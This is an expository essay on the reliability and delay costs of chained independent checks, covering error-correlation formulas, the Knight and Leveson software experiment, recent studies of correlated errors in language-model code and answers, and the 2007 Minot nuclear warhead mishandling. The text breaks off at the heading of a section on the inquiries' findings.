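# Sequential independent checks before high-risk access is granted: reliability against delay

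## How a chain of checks works, and what it costs

Sequential independent checking means granting a dangerous power only after several examiners, one after another, have each agreed to it. Armed forces use it for the custody of nuclear warheads, regulators for radioactive sources and new aircraft, and some AI companies for models that can attack computer systems. Any one examiner will sometimes make a mistake, and the next is meant to catch it. How well this works depends mostly on whether the examiners make the same mistakes. Each extra examiner also adds delay, which falls largely on applicants who have done nothing wrong.

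A gate is a point at which an authority withholds access until an applicant or product has passed a set of checks. A checker is any person, body or program that examines the case and can pass or refuse it. A false grant gives access to an applicant or product that should have failed, and a false refusal denies access to one that should have passed. A checker's miss rate is the share of bad cases that it passes, and a chain's joint miss rate is the share of bad cases that all its checkers pass.

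Gates come in three broad forms, and most real ones mix them. Layered certification adds one check on top of another: a manufacturer tests its product, a reviewer checks the tests, and a government office checks the review. Authorities often delegate the lower layers to the applicant's own staff or a hired body. In independent referee review, a person or committee that had no part in the first judgment makes a second one on the same case. Witnessed licensing requires an official to see the site, the people or the test in person rather than rely on documents alone.

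The forms differ in what information the later checker has. Reviewers at the upper layers of a certification stack mostly read what those at the lower layers wrote, so a false statement at the bottom can pass through every layer. A referee reassesses the same evidence, which helps against bad reasoning but less against bad evidence, while a witness provides new evidence.

### All must approve, or one approval is enough

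Take an invented case with round numbers. A thousand people apply for access, and 10 of them are bad, in the sense that they should not get it. Each check misses 10% of the bad applicants, wrongly refuses 5% of the good ones and takes 30 days. A single check then produces one false grant and 49.5 false refusals. (The fractions are averages over many such batches.)

The effect of a second check depends on how the authority combines the verdicts. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, a discussion paper that became an article in the *American Economic Review* (1986), the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985) compared two arrangements for choosing investment projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if a lower bureau and then a higher bureau approve it. In a polyarchy, a project that one firm rejects can go to another, and one approval is enough. If each checker independently approves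 a given project with probability *a*, the hierarchy approves it with probability *a*² and the polyarchy with probability 2*a* − *a*². The polyarchy's probability of approval is therefore higher by 2*a*(1 − *a*), unless *a* is 0 or 1, when the two are equal.

That gap exists for both good and bad projects, so a hierarchy approves fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but also rejects more good ones. If checkers never erred, the two would choose the same projects. In the invented case, the rules compare as follows, where φ is how strongly the two checkers' misses are correlated (0 means not at all).

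| Rule | False grants, φ = 0 | False grants, φ = 0.4 | False refusals | Good applicants who wait a second 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 1.0 | 1.0 | 49.5 | 0 |
| Both must approve | 0.1 | 0.46 | 96.5 | 940.5 |
| One approval is enough | 1.9 | 1.54 | 2.5 | 49.5 |

Neither rule is better in general. Sah and Stiglitz point out that the two differ only when one checker says yes and the other says no, so the choice between them depends on which applicants get these mixed reviews. Here, with independent errors, that group contains about 94 good applicants and 1.8 bad ones, or 52 good for each bad. Refusing them all makes sense only if one false grant does more than 52 times the harm of one false refusal. That ratio would be absurdly high for a business looking for profitable ideas, but it may be low for a warhead or a strong radioactive source, which is why access to dangerous powers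 nearly always requires every checker to agree.

Researchers have measured the same trade-off in breast cancer screening. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 breast X-rays, each examined by two readers who did not see each other's verdicts. The first reader called back 2,928 women for further tests, and 616 of them had cancer. The second reader called back another 612 and found 82 more cancers. The second reader's alarms added to the first's, just as a second checker's refusals do at a gate, with between six and seven false alarms for each further cancer found. That ratio is far better than 52 to one, mainly because these readers rarely raised false alarms.

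### When checkers miss the same cases

The figure of 0.1 false grants assumes independent errors: one checker's miss does not make the other's more likely. Then the joint miss rate of two equal checkers is just *p* × *p*, where *p* is the miss rate of each. In general it is

joint miss rate = *p*² + φ*p*(1 − *p*)

where φ is the correlation between their misses. At φ = 0 the second term drops out. At φ = 1 the two checkers miss exactly the same cases and the expression collapses to *p*, as if the second checker had stayed at home. With *p* at 10%, the joint miss rate is 1% at φ = 0, 4.6% at φ = 0.4 and 10% at φ = 1.

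The formula follows from the definition of a correlation, and medical statisticians use it in a slightly different form. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for an infection in sheep, multiplies the two tests' miss rates and adds a covariance term, which is φ*p*(1 − *p*) when both checkers have the same miss rate *p*.

The only bad applicants who reach the second checker are those the first checker passed. If the two checkers' errors are independent, the second misses 10% of these applicants. At φ = 0.4 it misses 46% of them, because they are disproportionately the ones that it also finds hard to catch. Its overall miss rate is still 10%, so testing it alone would not reveal the difference. In the invented batch, the second check stops 0.9 further false grants at φ = 0 and only 0.54 at φ = 0.4.

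Checkers' failures can also be negatively correlated. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes that when two programs back each other up and their failures have a negative covariance, the pair is more reliable than if they failed independently. For checkers, this means that each is strong where the other is weak. If two checkers each have a 10% miss rate, a φ of only about −0.11 would reduce their joint miss rate to zero. An authority free to choose its second checker would look for this, and might well accept one who is worse overall.

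The usual worry, though, is that checkers' errors are positively correlated. Some cases are harder for everybody, an effect that Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modelled for separately written computer programs. Checkers may also share a blind spot, a kind of bad case that several of them miss for the same reason, such as a common assumption, data source or training. Organisationally independent checkers can still share one. Two agencies with separate staff and budgets will both pass a forger if they both trust the same forged letter.

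A common-cause failure occurs when several safeguards fail together from one cause. In *Update on Common-Cause Failure Experience and Mitigation Practices*, a survey of control systems for nuclear plants and other industries, Wood, Muhlheim and colleagues (2013) stress that multiplying the safeguards' separate failure probabilities does not give the probability of such a failure. Typically, every safeguard has the same hidden fault, which is harmless until some condition triggers it in all of them at once.

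One of their examples is the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, in June 1996. The rocket carried two units to measure its orientation and movement, one active and one on standby. Both ran identical hardware and software, and the software came largely from the earlier Ariane 4, which built up horizontal speed more slowly. Soon after lift-off, the software tried to convert a value tied to that speed into a 16-bit number too small to hold it, and the standby unit shut down. About 72 milliseconds later, the active unit hit the same error and failed too. The flight computer read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket broke up 37 seconds after launch, at a loss of more than $370 million. The spare unit would have been useful against a loose wire or a random breakdown, but φ was 1 for this fault because both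 units ran the same software.

Blind spots matter even more in longer chains. Suppose one shared blind spot causes all of the correlation at φ = 0.4. Then about 4.3% of bad applicants would be invisible to every checker, and each checker would independently miss 6% of the rest. A second check would lower the joint miss rate from 10% to 4.6%, and a third would lower it to 4.28%, but further checks of the same type could never bring it below 4.26%. In the batch of 1,000, the third check would stop about 0.03 more false grants, while wrongly refusing some 45 more good applicants and making nearly 900 wait another month.

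According to a well-known result in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), enough fallible deciders, suitably arranged, can reach perfect decisions so long as their judgments are better than random, and cost is the only obstacle. This depends on errors averaging out as more deciders are added. Errors from a blind spot that every available checker shares do not average out, so spending more on checkers cannot make the gate perfect.

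φ is hard to determine. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that medical researchers commonly assume independence because it simplifies the mathematics, and that manufacturers typically do not report how their tests depend on one another. In nuclear engineering, Wood and colleagues found good qualitative reasons to use safeguards of different designs, but no way yet to calculate how much a given difference helps, and they left open how much diversity is enough.

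Ordinary records are of little use for measuring how often the whole chain wrongly grants access, because a false grant looks the same as a correct one until something goes wrong. Investigators can measure this directly with covert tests, in which they submit applications that the gate should refuse. To rule out a joint miss rate of 4.6% at the usual 95% confidence level, they would need about 64 covert applications, all of them refused. A handful of tests can expose a very unreliable gate, but cannot distinguish a 1% miss rate from a 5% one.

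### The break-even point

So when is a second check worth having? Let *H* be the harm of one false grant, *L* the loss from one false refusal and *D* the cost of one day's delay to one good applicant. Write *B* for the number of bad applicants, *G* for the number of good ones, *r* for the rate of false refusal and *t* for the days that the check takes. Leaving aside the checkers' own wages, a second check in sequence pays for itself if

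*B* *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − φ) *H* > *G*(1 − *r*)(*rL* + *tD*)

On the left is the harm from the false grants that the check stops. On the right are the good applicants who passed the first check, all of whom now wait *t* days and a fraction *r* of whom the second checker wrongly refuses. In the invented case this comes to

0.9(1 − φ) *H* > 47*L* + 28,200*D*

The 28,200 is 940 good applicants times 30 days.

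The correlation appears only on the left. A second checker who shares the first one's blind spots costs as much in waiting as one who does not, and delivers less. Say that a wrongly refused applicant loses the equivalent of a year's delay. At φ = 0 the second check is then worthwhile if a false grant does more harm than about 138 years of delay to a single applicant. At φ = 0.4 the threshold rises to about 230 years, and at φ = 1 no harm is large enough, because the check prevents none. (Some 62% of the cost in this example is waiting, and the rest comes from false refusals.)

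For very grave harms, even the 230-year threshold may be easy to clear. But clearing it doesn't show that the design is the best one, since the authority could often use its effort differently. Replacing a like-minded second checker (φ = 0.4) with one whose errors are independent stops a further 0.36 false grants without adding any delay, whereas adding a third checker with the same blind spot stops about 0.03 and makes everyone wait another month.

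The threshold also depends on the quality of the pool. If only one applicant in 1,000 were bad, it would be about ten times higher. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, reach a similar conclusion for chains of any length, that a hierarchy should have fewer levels when the pool is better or evaluations are more expensive.

The estimate of 47 false refusals assumes that checkers' errors on good applicants are independent, but checkers who miss the same bad applicants may also wrongly refuse the same good ones. If those errors also had a correlation of 0.4, the second check would wrongly refuse about 28 more good applicants instead of 47. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes the same pattern in medicine when one positive result is enough for a diagnosis: correlated results on sick patients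 make a pair of tests less accurate, while correlated results on healthy patients make it more accurate. A second checker who tends to make the same errors as the first therefore catches fewer bad applicants than a more independent one would, but also wrongly refuses fewer good ones, and the delay is the same. The review also cites work showing that for some combinations of error rates and stakes, adding a test makes the whole sequence worse.

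### In sequence or at the same time

Checkers who must all approve a request can still work at the same time instead of taking turns. Sah and Stiglitz compare a hierarchy, where each level examines only the projects the level below has approved, with a committee whose members all examine every project at once and must approve it unanimously. Both accept the same projects. The hierarchy takes less work, but its delays add up. Of the arrangements they studied, the hierarchy has the largest delay cost and the committee has the smallest.

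Running the checks in sequence saves very little work in the invented case. The first checker refuses 58.5 applicants, so the sequence takes about 1,941 examinations, 3% fewer than the 2,000 needed to run both checks at once. But it makes about 940 good applicants wait an extra 30 days. If both checks ran at once, the delay term would disappear from the break-even condition and the threshold would fall from 138 years to 52 (or from 230 to 87 at φ = 0.4). Most people designing a gate for a pool like this one should probably run the checks at the same time.

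Checking in sequence saves more work when most applicants are bad. If 900 of the 1,000 applicants are bad, the first checker passes only 185 files, and the sequence saves 815 of the 2,000 examinations. Some checks also have to run in sequence. For example, a reviewer who goes over a manufacturer's test results has to wait for the tests.

If the checks run in sequence, one that takes little work and refuses many applicants usually goes first. Suppose that a document check takes one day of work and refuses 30% of applicants, while a site visit takes ten days and refuses 10%. Checking documents first takes an average of 1 + 0.7 × 10 = 8 days of work per applicant, compared with 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9 days if the visit comes first. The general rule for two checks is to divide the work each takes by the share of applicants it refuses, and to start with the check that has the smaller result. Tuberculosis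 clinics can follow the same logic. Fanshawe and colleagues describe a strategy in which patients have a skin test first and only those who test positive have a second test.

An early refusal is final in this ordering, so a crude first check may reject good applicants whom a more accurate one would have passed. Sah and Stiglitz describe the resulting dilemma over where to put the more accurate check. Putting it first improves everything that follows, but it then has to examine every applicant. If it comes later, it has fewer applicants to examine but cannot reverse earlier refusals.

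Long chains also need a deadline default, a rule for whether an applicant passes, fails or keeps waiting when a checker doesn't finish in time. This rule can matter more than the checker's skill. For example, a checker might miss 10% of bad applicants and wrongly refuse 5% of good ones when it finishes in time, but run out of time on a fifth of each group. Its overall miss rate rises to 28% if unfinished files pass by default, and its overall false refusal rate rises to 24% if they fail.

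### What the later checker knows

Checkers know they are part of a chain, which gives them some reason to read less strictly. The first checker knows that someone else will look again. The second may expect to find almost nothing, because in the invented case the first check reduces the share of bad applicants from one in 100 to about one in 940.

Sah and Stiglitz show that this can be rational. When reviewers can choose their own bar, the best bar is lower in a hierarchy than in a polyarchy, where each firm can approve a project with nobody to check it afterwards. They also find that a poor pool of projects favours the hierarchy when error rates are fixed, but favours the polyarchy in an example where the bars are adjustable and a bad project loses as much as a good one gains.

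Decisions about high-risk access rarely have stakes as even as that, but slackening by checkers is still a concern. If two checkers whose errors correlate at φ = 0.4 each relax and miss 20% of bad applicants instead of 10%, together they miss 10.4%, slightly more than one strict checker would miss alone.

A check is also less independent when the checker can see an earlier verdict. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* used trial data on 1,119,191 women from 43 screening centres in England, where some second readers could see the first reader's decision and others could not. Second readers were more likely to call a woman back when they could see that the first reader had done so. When the second reader was blinded, the odds of recall were about 8% lower, and a larger share of the women recalled had cancer (22.1% against 20.6%).

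However, the study found no clear difference in the number of cancers detected. It showed readers going along with an alarm, which in an access check would mean extra false refusals. It is weaker evidence that a second checker would go along with a mistaken approval, which is more worrying, although the same habit of deference could plausibly produce both.

Hiding the first verdict is the obvious remedy, but it may also keep the later checker from learning something useful that the earlier one noticed. Sah and Stiglitz observe that a higher bureau with access to the lower bureau's observations can base its judgment on both sets. Sharing the evidence but withholding the first verdict until the second checker has written down theirs can provide part of the benefit of each approach.

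## Do separate workers make separate mistakes? The Knight and Leveson experiment

Hiding the first verdict stops a second checker from copying it, but two people who never speak can still make the same mistake. The best-known attempt to measure how often this happens tested a software engineering technique called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions side by side, and a voting routine adopts the majority's answer. Chen and Avizienis proposed the technique in the 1970s as a software counterpart to spare hardware. It was appealing because, if errors are independent, two versions that each fail on one input in 1,000 should both fail on the same input only once in a million.

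By the mid-1980s engineers were using the idea in practice. The Airbus A310 controlled its wing slats and flaps with two separately written programs. Swedish railways used another pair around Gothenburg, where the signals turned red if the two programs disagreed. But no experiment had included a proper statistical test of the assumption that such programs fail independently.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

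Knight and Leveson (1986) ran that test in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes, work out 15 mostly geometric conditions (for instance, whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius) and decide whether to unlock the launch button of an anti-missile interceptor. An earlier study had used the same problem and run into ambiguities, so Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other and answered questions by email.

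Every finished program had to pass 200 random test cases. Each program got a different set, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or any of its 241 output values was wrong.

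The programs were individually very good. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst failed 9,656 times, on just under 1% of inputs. The average was about 700 failures per million inputs.

But the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. At least two programs failed on 1,255 of the million inputs, compared with about 126 expected under independence. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. Three or more programs should have failed together on fewer than one input, but they did so on 704, including two on which eight programs failed.

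Voting still helped. On average, a majority vote among three of the programs failed about 40 times per million inputs, roughly 18 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once per million inputs.

### What the shared faults looked like

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved more than one program. Working at different universities did not prevent shared faults; in their preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared at both. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them too.

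The faults they describe as unique to single programs were slips. One programmer typed the wrong index in a list of coordinates, which caused 1,297 failures, and another forgot to set a function's result on one path through the code. The shared faults were more obscure and usually came from a gap in a programmer's understanding of the mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but they can give different results in a computer's limited-precision arithmetic. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, but forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line.

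The same mistake did not always produce the same failures. The cosine fault made individual programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two programs fail on the same input only eight times. The forgotten 180 degrees caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and all 37 occurred on inputs where the first program also failed. Programs also failed on the same inputs because of faults that looked unrelated. Comparing two checkers' reasoning for matching errors is therefore a poor way to find out whether they miss the same cases.

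Knight and Leveson suggested that the versions shared so many faults because some parts of a problem are harder for everybody. They also suggested that compilers and tests may catch one-off slips but miss common misunderstandings. If so, testing each version more thoroughly would lower its failure rate but make the remaining failures more alike.

### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and three of his former students, Kelly, Lyu and Joseph, criticised the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length and answer them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

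One objection was that experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had produced different results. Six versions of a flight-control program had contained 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA team had counted identical faults, not simultaneous failures, and had never tested for independence. They added that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ.

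The critics also blamed casual methods, citing the student programmers, the lack of a common development standard and an acceptance test of only 200 cases. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while the one UCLA experiment with a published figure had a failure rate of 27%, though its inputs may have been deliberately difficult. The 200 cases were an entry check for the experiment, in addition to the students' own testing. Knight and Leveson also cited a study by Shimeall and Leveson, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures.

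Joseph made the subtler point that a voting system gives a wrong result only when the failing versions produce similar wrong answers. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no usable answer has also failed. Their reply is fair for an interceptor, which has to act. Joseph's argument fits the Swedish signals better, because disagreement there led to a safe stop.

Knight and Leveson had a much stronger case than their critics on independence. A NASA-led team repeated the work with 20 programs from four universities, using a development method close to the one at UCLA, and again rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports the study, and Knight and his critic Kelly both co-wrote it. The critics also conjectured that a stricter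 process would make shared failures rare, but they had no data to support this at the time of the reply. Knight and Leveson had studied only one small problem, and they wrote that the result might not extend to other programs and did not show that N-version programming never works.

### Why hard inputs defeat people who never met

A model by Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explains how programs can fail together when their authors have shared nothing but the problem. Let θ(*x*) be the chance that a program fails on input *x*, if someone picks that program at random from all those that programmers might have written. Now pick two programs separately. On any one input, neither program affects the other, so the chance that both fail is θ(*x*) × θ(*x*). Averaging over all inputs gives

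P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The second equality is the definition of variance. The squared mean is the result under independence, and the variance is added to it. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose two programs never fail on 99% of inputs, but each has a 10% chance of failing on any of the rest. Each program's overall failure rate is then 0.1%, and squaring it gives one joint failure per million inputs. The true figure is 1% × 10% × 10%, or 100 per million. It is higher even though the programmers haven't copied each other or read the same bad textbook, because when one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, and the other program is more likely to fail on it too.

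The variance of θ takes the place of φ*p*(1 − *p*) in the formula for the joint miss rate, with *p* as the mean of θ. Knight and Leveson's tables are detailed enough to estimate it. Two of their programs picked at random failed together on about 13 inputs per million, 26 times the 0.5 per million that independence would give (the square of the mean). This increase came from a φ of only about 0.02, whereas a φ of 0.4 raised the joint miss rate by a factor of only 4.6 for the invented checkers, who each miss 10% of bad applicants. Multiplying the separate rates is most misleading when each checker is excellent, because the product is then so small that even a slight correlation adds far more than the product itself.

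In the same figures, when one program failed, a second failed on the same input less than 2% of the time. A spare program was therefore useful, but far less so than multiplying the programs' failure rates would suggest.

### Choosing methods that fail in different places

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both programs come from the same pool. Littlewood and Miller (1989) dropped that assumption and let the two programs come from different development methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of hard inputs. Then

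P(both fail) = mean of θ_A × mean of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, so two deliberately different methods can in principle fail together less often than independent ones would, as checkers with opposite strengths do. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites this result and proposes measuring independence directly, by dividing the second checker's miss rate on the first worker's own errors by its miss rate on errors that somebody else planted. A ratio of 1 means independence, and a ratio below 1 means that the two compensate for each other's weaknesses.

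Reaching a ratio below 1 is hard. Suppose each method in the earlier example has its own 1% of hard inputs. If the two sets don't overlap, the programs never fail together. If the methods share a tenth of their hard inputs, joint failures rise to 10 per million, ten times the independent level. The ratio falls below 1 only when they share less than 1% of their hard inputs.

The chance that both members of a mixed pair fail is always at most the average of the chances for a pair from method A and a pair from method B. This is because (θ_A − θ_B)² cannot be negative, so θ_A × θ_B is never larger than the average of θ_A² and θ_B². Someone who cannot tell which method is better therefore does at least as well, on average, by using one of each as by picking one method at random for both.

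This won't help much unless the methods tend to fail in different cases. Programmers at universities 3,000 miles apart evidently found the same cases difficult. Nuclear engineers go further and build protection systems whose channels measure different physical quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow.

### A second channel simple enough to be perfect

An engineer cannot work out from any of this how often one particular pair of programs will fail together. Testing cannot establish it either when the acceptable rate is very low. US aviation regulators, for example, want critical aircraft systems to fail no more than about once in a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at such low failure rates.

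Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way round this for one special design. Their example is the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where either of two channels can shut the reactor down. The main channel runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim they had no faults, so it was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The backup is hard-wired, uses no software and does much less, and it is simple enough that its builders might claim it has no design faults.

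For the backup, Littlewood and Rushby therefore ask how likely it is to contain any fault, and leave aside how often it fails. Both channels can fail on the same demand only if the backup is imperfect. So the chance of a joint failure is at most the chance that the main channel fails and the backup is imperfect. Whether the backup has a fault does not depend on which demand arrives. It is equally true or false on easy demands and hard ones, so a failure of the main channel on today's demand is no evidence about it. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied after all:

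P(both fail) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B

where *p*_A is the main channel's failure rate and *p*_B is the probability that the backup is imperfect. Eckhardt and Lee's variance drops out because a program's failures vary from input to input and its imperfection does not. If *p*_A is one in 1,000 and *p*_B is one in 100, both channels fail together on at most one demand in 100,000. The bound is a cautious one, since it treats an imperfect backup as if it failed every time the main channel did.

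Testing alone won't establish that second figure, because a channel can pass every test and still contain a fault. Littlewood and Rushby list what could support it: a formal specification that correctly captures the dangerous failures, a mathematical proof that the channel meets this specification, and a clean record in testing. They define perfection as never suffering one of those dangerous failures, which is a narrower demand than meeting every detailed requirement. To interpret a probability of one in 100, they suggest imagining all the channels that the same kind of process might have produced for the same problem. The probability is the share of those channels that would contain a fault, and assigning it takes a good deal of judgement.

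The assessors' own uncertainty can also reintroduce correlation. The multiplication is valid if *p*_A and *p*_B are known, but in practice people estimate them, and one misunderstanding could make both estimates too low. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the engineers understood the hazard. If they did, *p*_A is 0.0005 and *p*_B is 0.005. If they did not, both figures are 11 times higher. The averages are still one in 1,000 and one in 100, but the expected bound is about one in 31,000 instead of one in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under assumptions they consider plausible, a safe bound needs estimates of just three parameters.

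The design has a familiar price. Since either channel can shut the reactor down, the backup may also add needless shutdowns.

A gate for people could use the same idea by pairing a broad human judgement with a very narrow mechanical check, such as a lock that needs a key kept elsewhere. The bound would cover only the kind of failure that the mechanical check rules out completely.

### Language models repeat the experiment

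Knight and Leveson needed a group of students to write their 27 programs. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can now write such programs cheaply, and researchers have asked whether different models make different mistakes.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave Knight and Leveson's specification to coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running code. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200-case entry test. On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

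Geometry was again the main source of error. Two of the 15 conditions depend on the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which is much too big for a long, flat triangle. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three programming languages. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

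A majority vote among three programs reduced the average from 387 failures per million to 131, a factor of three, compared with a factor of about 18 for the students' programs. Even the factor of three overstates the benefit of voting, because one very poor program accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173. Voting is good at removing an outlier like that but can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share.

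A broader study had a similar result. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of instruction. They discarded any program that failed a few basic tests. Of the rest, 88% were right on average. A majority vote among five programs raised this to 91%, and that increase was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. The share was almost the same, 43%, with three programs voting.

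When all five programs came from the same model, voting captured only 24%. Mixing models helped most, mixing programming languages helped a little, and asking a model for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. With five programs, the least correlated pair of models captured 69%, but no combination did better than the strongest single model alone.

The overlap was greater on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allows, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's account of hard cases. Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most rested on the same misconception. The researchers left out the largest models because of cost and chose problems that were neither trivial nor too hard for the models they tested, so the 44% may not carry over to stronger systems or other kinds of work.

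Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, where random guessing would give 33%. On the second, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% for guessing. Models from the same company agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

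This seems to conflict with Nogueira and colleagues' finding that the stronger models had the more distinctive failures, but the two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues considered only questions that both models got wrong, and checked whether the wrong answers matched. Two excellent models could score high on that measure and still rarely both be wrong on the same question. Neither study gives the joint miss rate of two models that examine the same applicants, which an authority would need to know.

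Kim and colleagues tested models as checkers of other models by using one model's answers as the key for grading the rest, a common shortcut when no human has marked the questions. The grading model counted a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same error. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company.

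## People checking people: the Minot warheads and hospital double checks

Two programs can share a fault, but each still runs in full every time. People who check one another's work can also rush or skip a check because they trust somebody else to have done it. Their checks can then stop being independent, even if the checkers started out with different skills and information. This happened at Minot Air Force Base in August 2007, and a bomber carried six nuclear warheads across the United States without anybody on board knowing.

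### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

The US Air Force was moving cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Technicians at Minot removed the nuclear warheads, and B-52 bombers then flew the missiles south. Each bomber carried a pylon of six missiles under each wing. Major General Douglas Raaberg, who led the Air Force's inquiry into what went wrong, explains in *Commander Directed Report of Investigation* (2007) that planners preferred flying partly because it would take eight months, compared with 24 months by ground.

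The original plan for 30 August listed two pylons, G2203 and G2377. In mid-August a maintenance supervisor replaced G2203 with a third pylon, G2358, which had parts closer to expiry. Technicians prepared G2358 for the flight and left the warheads in G2203. But the slides supervisors used at meetings still listed G2203. A week later an officer approved slides listing G2203 for delivery to the aircraft, and somebody copied the number from a meeting onto a whiteboard.

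A missile looks the same from the outside with or without a warhead. To tell the difference, a person has to shine a flashlight through a small diamond-shaped window and read the label inside. Several people should have confirmed what was in G2203 before take-off. The table combines Raaberg's account with the one in the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), which a panel of outside advisers wrote for the Pentagon.

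| Point in the move | Check owed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the shelter | The handling team reads the label on every missile inside | Nobody noticed the warheads in G2203 |
| Hitching the trailer | The tow driver confirms the payload | Neither driver did |
| Leaving the storage area | The munitions controller confirms the pylon's status | He gave permission without looking it up |
| Arriving at the aircraft | The crew chief confirms the payload | The crew chief accepted it unchecked |
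| Loading | The load crew confirms that each missile is in its safe setting, but not what it contains | The crew did this in full |
| Before take-off | The radar navigator checks the payload of all 12 missiles | The navigator looked at one, on the harmless pylon |

The two inquiries differ slightly on who was required to make which checks. The Defense Science Board counts four payload checks, including the crew chief's. Raaberg does not mention a check by the crew chief but includes the controller's.

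The Defense Science Board estimated that the check at the shelter should have taken about 45 minutes. The team had G2203 out of the shelter, which held five pylons, in 22 minutes. One team member testified that he told two colleagues to check G2203 while he and another man looked at the other four. He didn't see a flashlight or a checklist, so he asked whether G2203 was "good to go", and by his account a colleague said yes. Another airman denied that anyone had assigned him an inspection. The team also missed that G2377 carried two paper signs marking it as a ferry load, while G2203 had none.

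The tow drivers relied on what others had told them. The driver who towed G2377 admitted skipping his check because he was sure the pylon was harmless, and he was right about that one. Other witnesses said drivers often skipped the check if they had confirmed that the handling team had done it. Raaberg found no credible evidence that either driver had confirmed this.

One person, the head of the maintenance bay, did raise the alarm. While the team was at the shelters, she told a handling supervisor by phone that G2203 had never been through her shop. He promised to call her back and checked a schedule. It did not list G2203, which supported her, so he phoned the tow team. The man who answered told him he had the wrong schedule and that the number was on the whiteboard. The supervisor found G2203 on another schedule and on the board, decided the team was right and never called her back. But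 the whiteboard entry came from a meeting that had used the faulty slides, so it could not confirm that the slides were right.

The munitions controller's software still listed G2203 as carrying warheads. He told Raaberg that controllers did not usually look up a pylon's status when a crew moved it, and his supervisor said he had never trained controllers to do so.

The aircrew came from Barksdale, where one description of these flights was ferrying "carcasses" from one place to another. None of the crew had touched a real cruise missile. The navigator said their training called only for a spot check, and some members of the squadron habitually did only that. Even checking one of the 12 missiles at random would have had a 50% chance of finding a warhead, and checking one missile on each pylon would certainly have found one.

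After landing, the bomber sat at Barksdale for nine hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. Then the local convoy crew came to collect the missiles, checked them properly and found the warheads. The check could evidently catch the error, but it failed at Minot because people skipped it or did only part of it.

The crew could not have armed or launched the missiles, but in an emergency they could have dropped them without knowing what they were. *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), the Senate Armed Services Committee's record of a hearing on the flight, includes an Air Force assurance that there was never an unsafe condition. Under questioning, Lieutenant General Daniel Darnell conceded that the pilots had not known about the warheads and that the extra guards required for an armed aircraft had been absent at Minot.

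### What the inquiries blamed

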